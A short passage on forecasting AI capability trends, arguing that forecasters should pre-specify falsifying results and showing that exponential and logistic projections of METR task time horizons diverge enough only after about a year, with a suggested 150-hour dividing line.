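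Forecasters should specify in advance what result would count against them, so that they can't explain away a miss by redefining the approach or moving the date. The test has to be far enough ahead for the predictions to differ by more than the measurement error. Starting from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an exponential reaches 86 hours after six months, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours reaches 54. That gap is smaller than METR's usual error bars, so a result at six months would do little to distinguish the two curves. After a year, the exponential reaches 272 hours and the logistic curve 79. A forecaster could set the dividing line at 150 hours, with a result well above it counting against the ceiling and one well below it counting against the exponential. This works only if METR has enough tasks of that length by then, so the forecaster should also name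 a second measure before the year begins.
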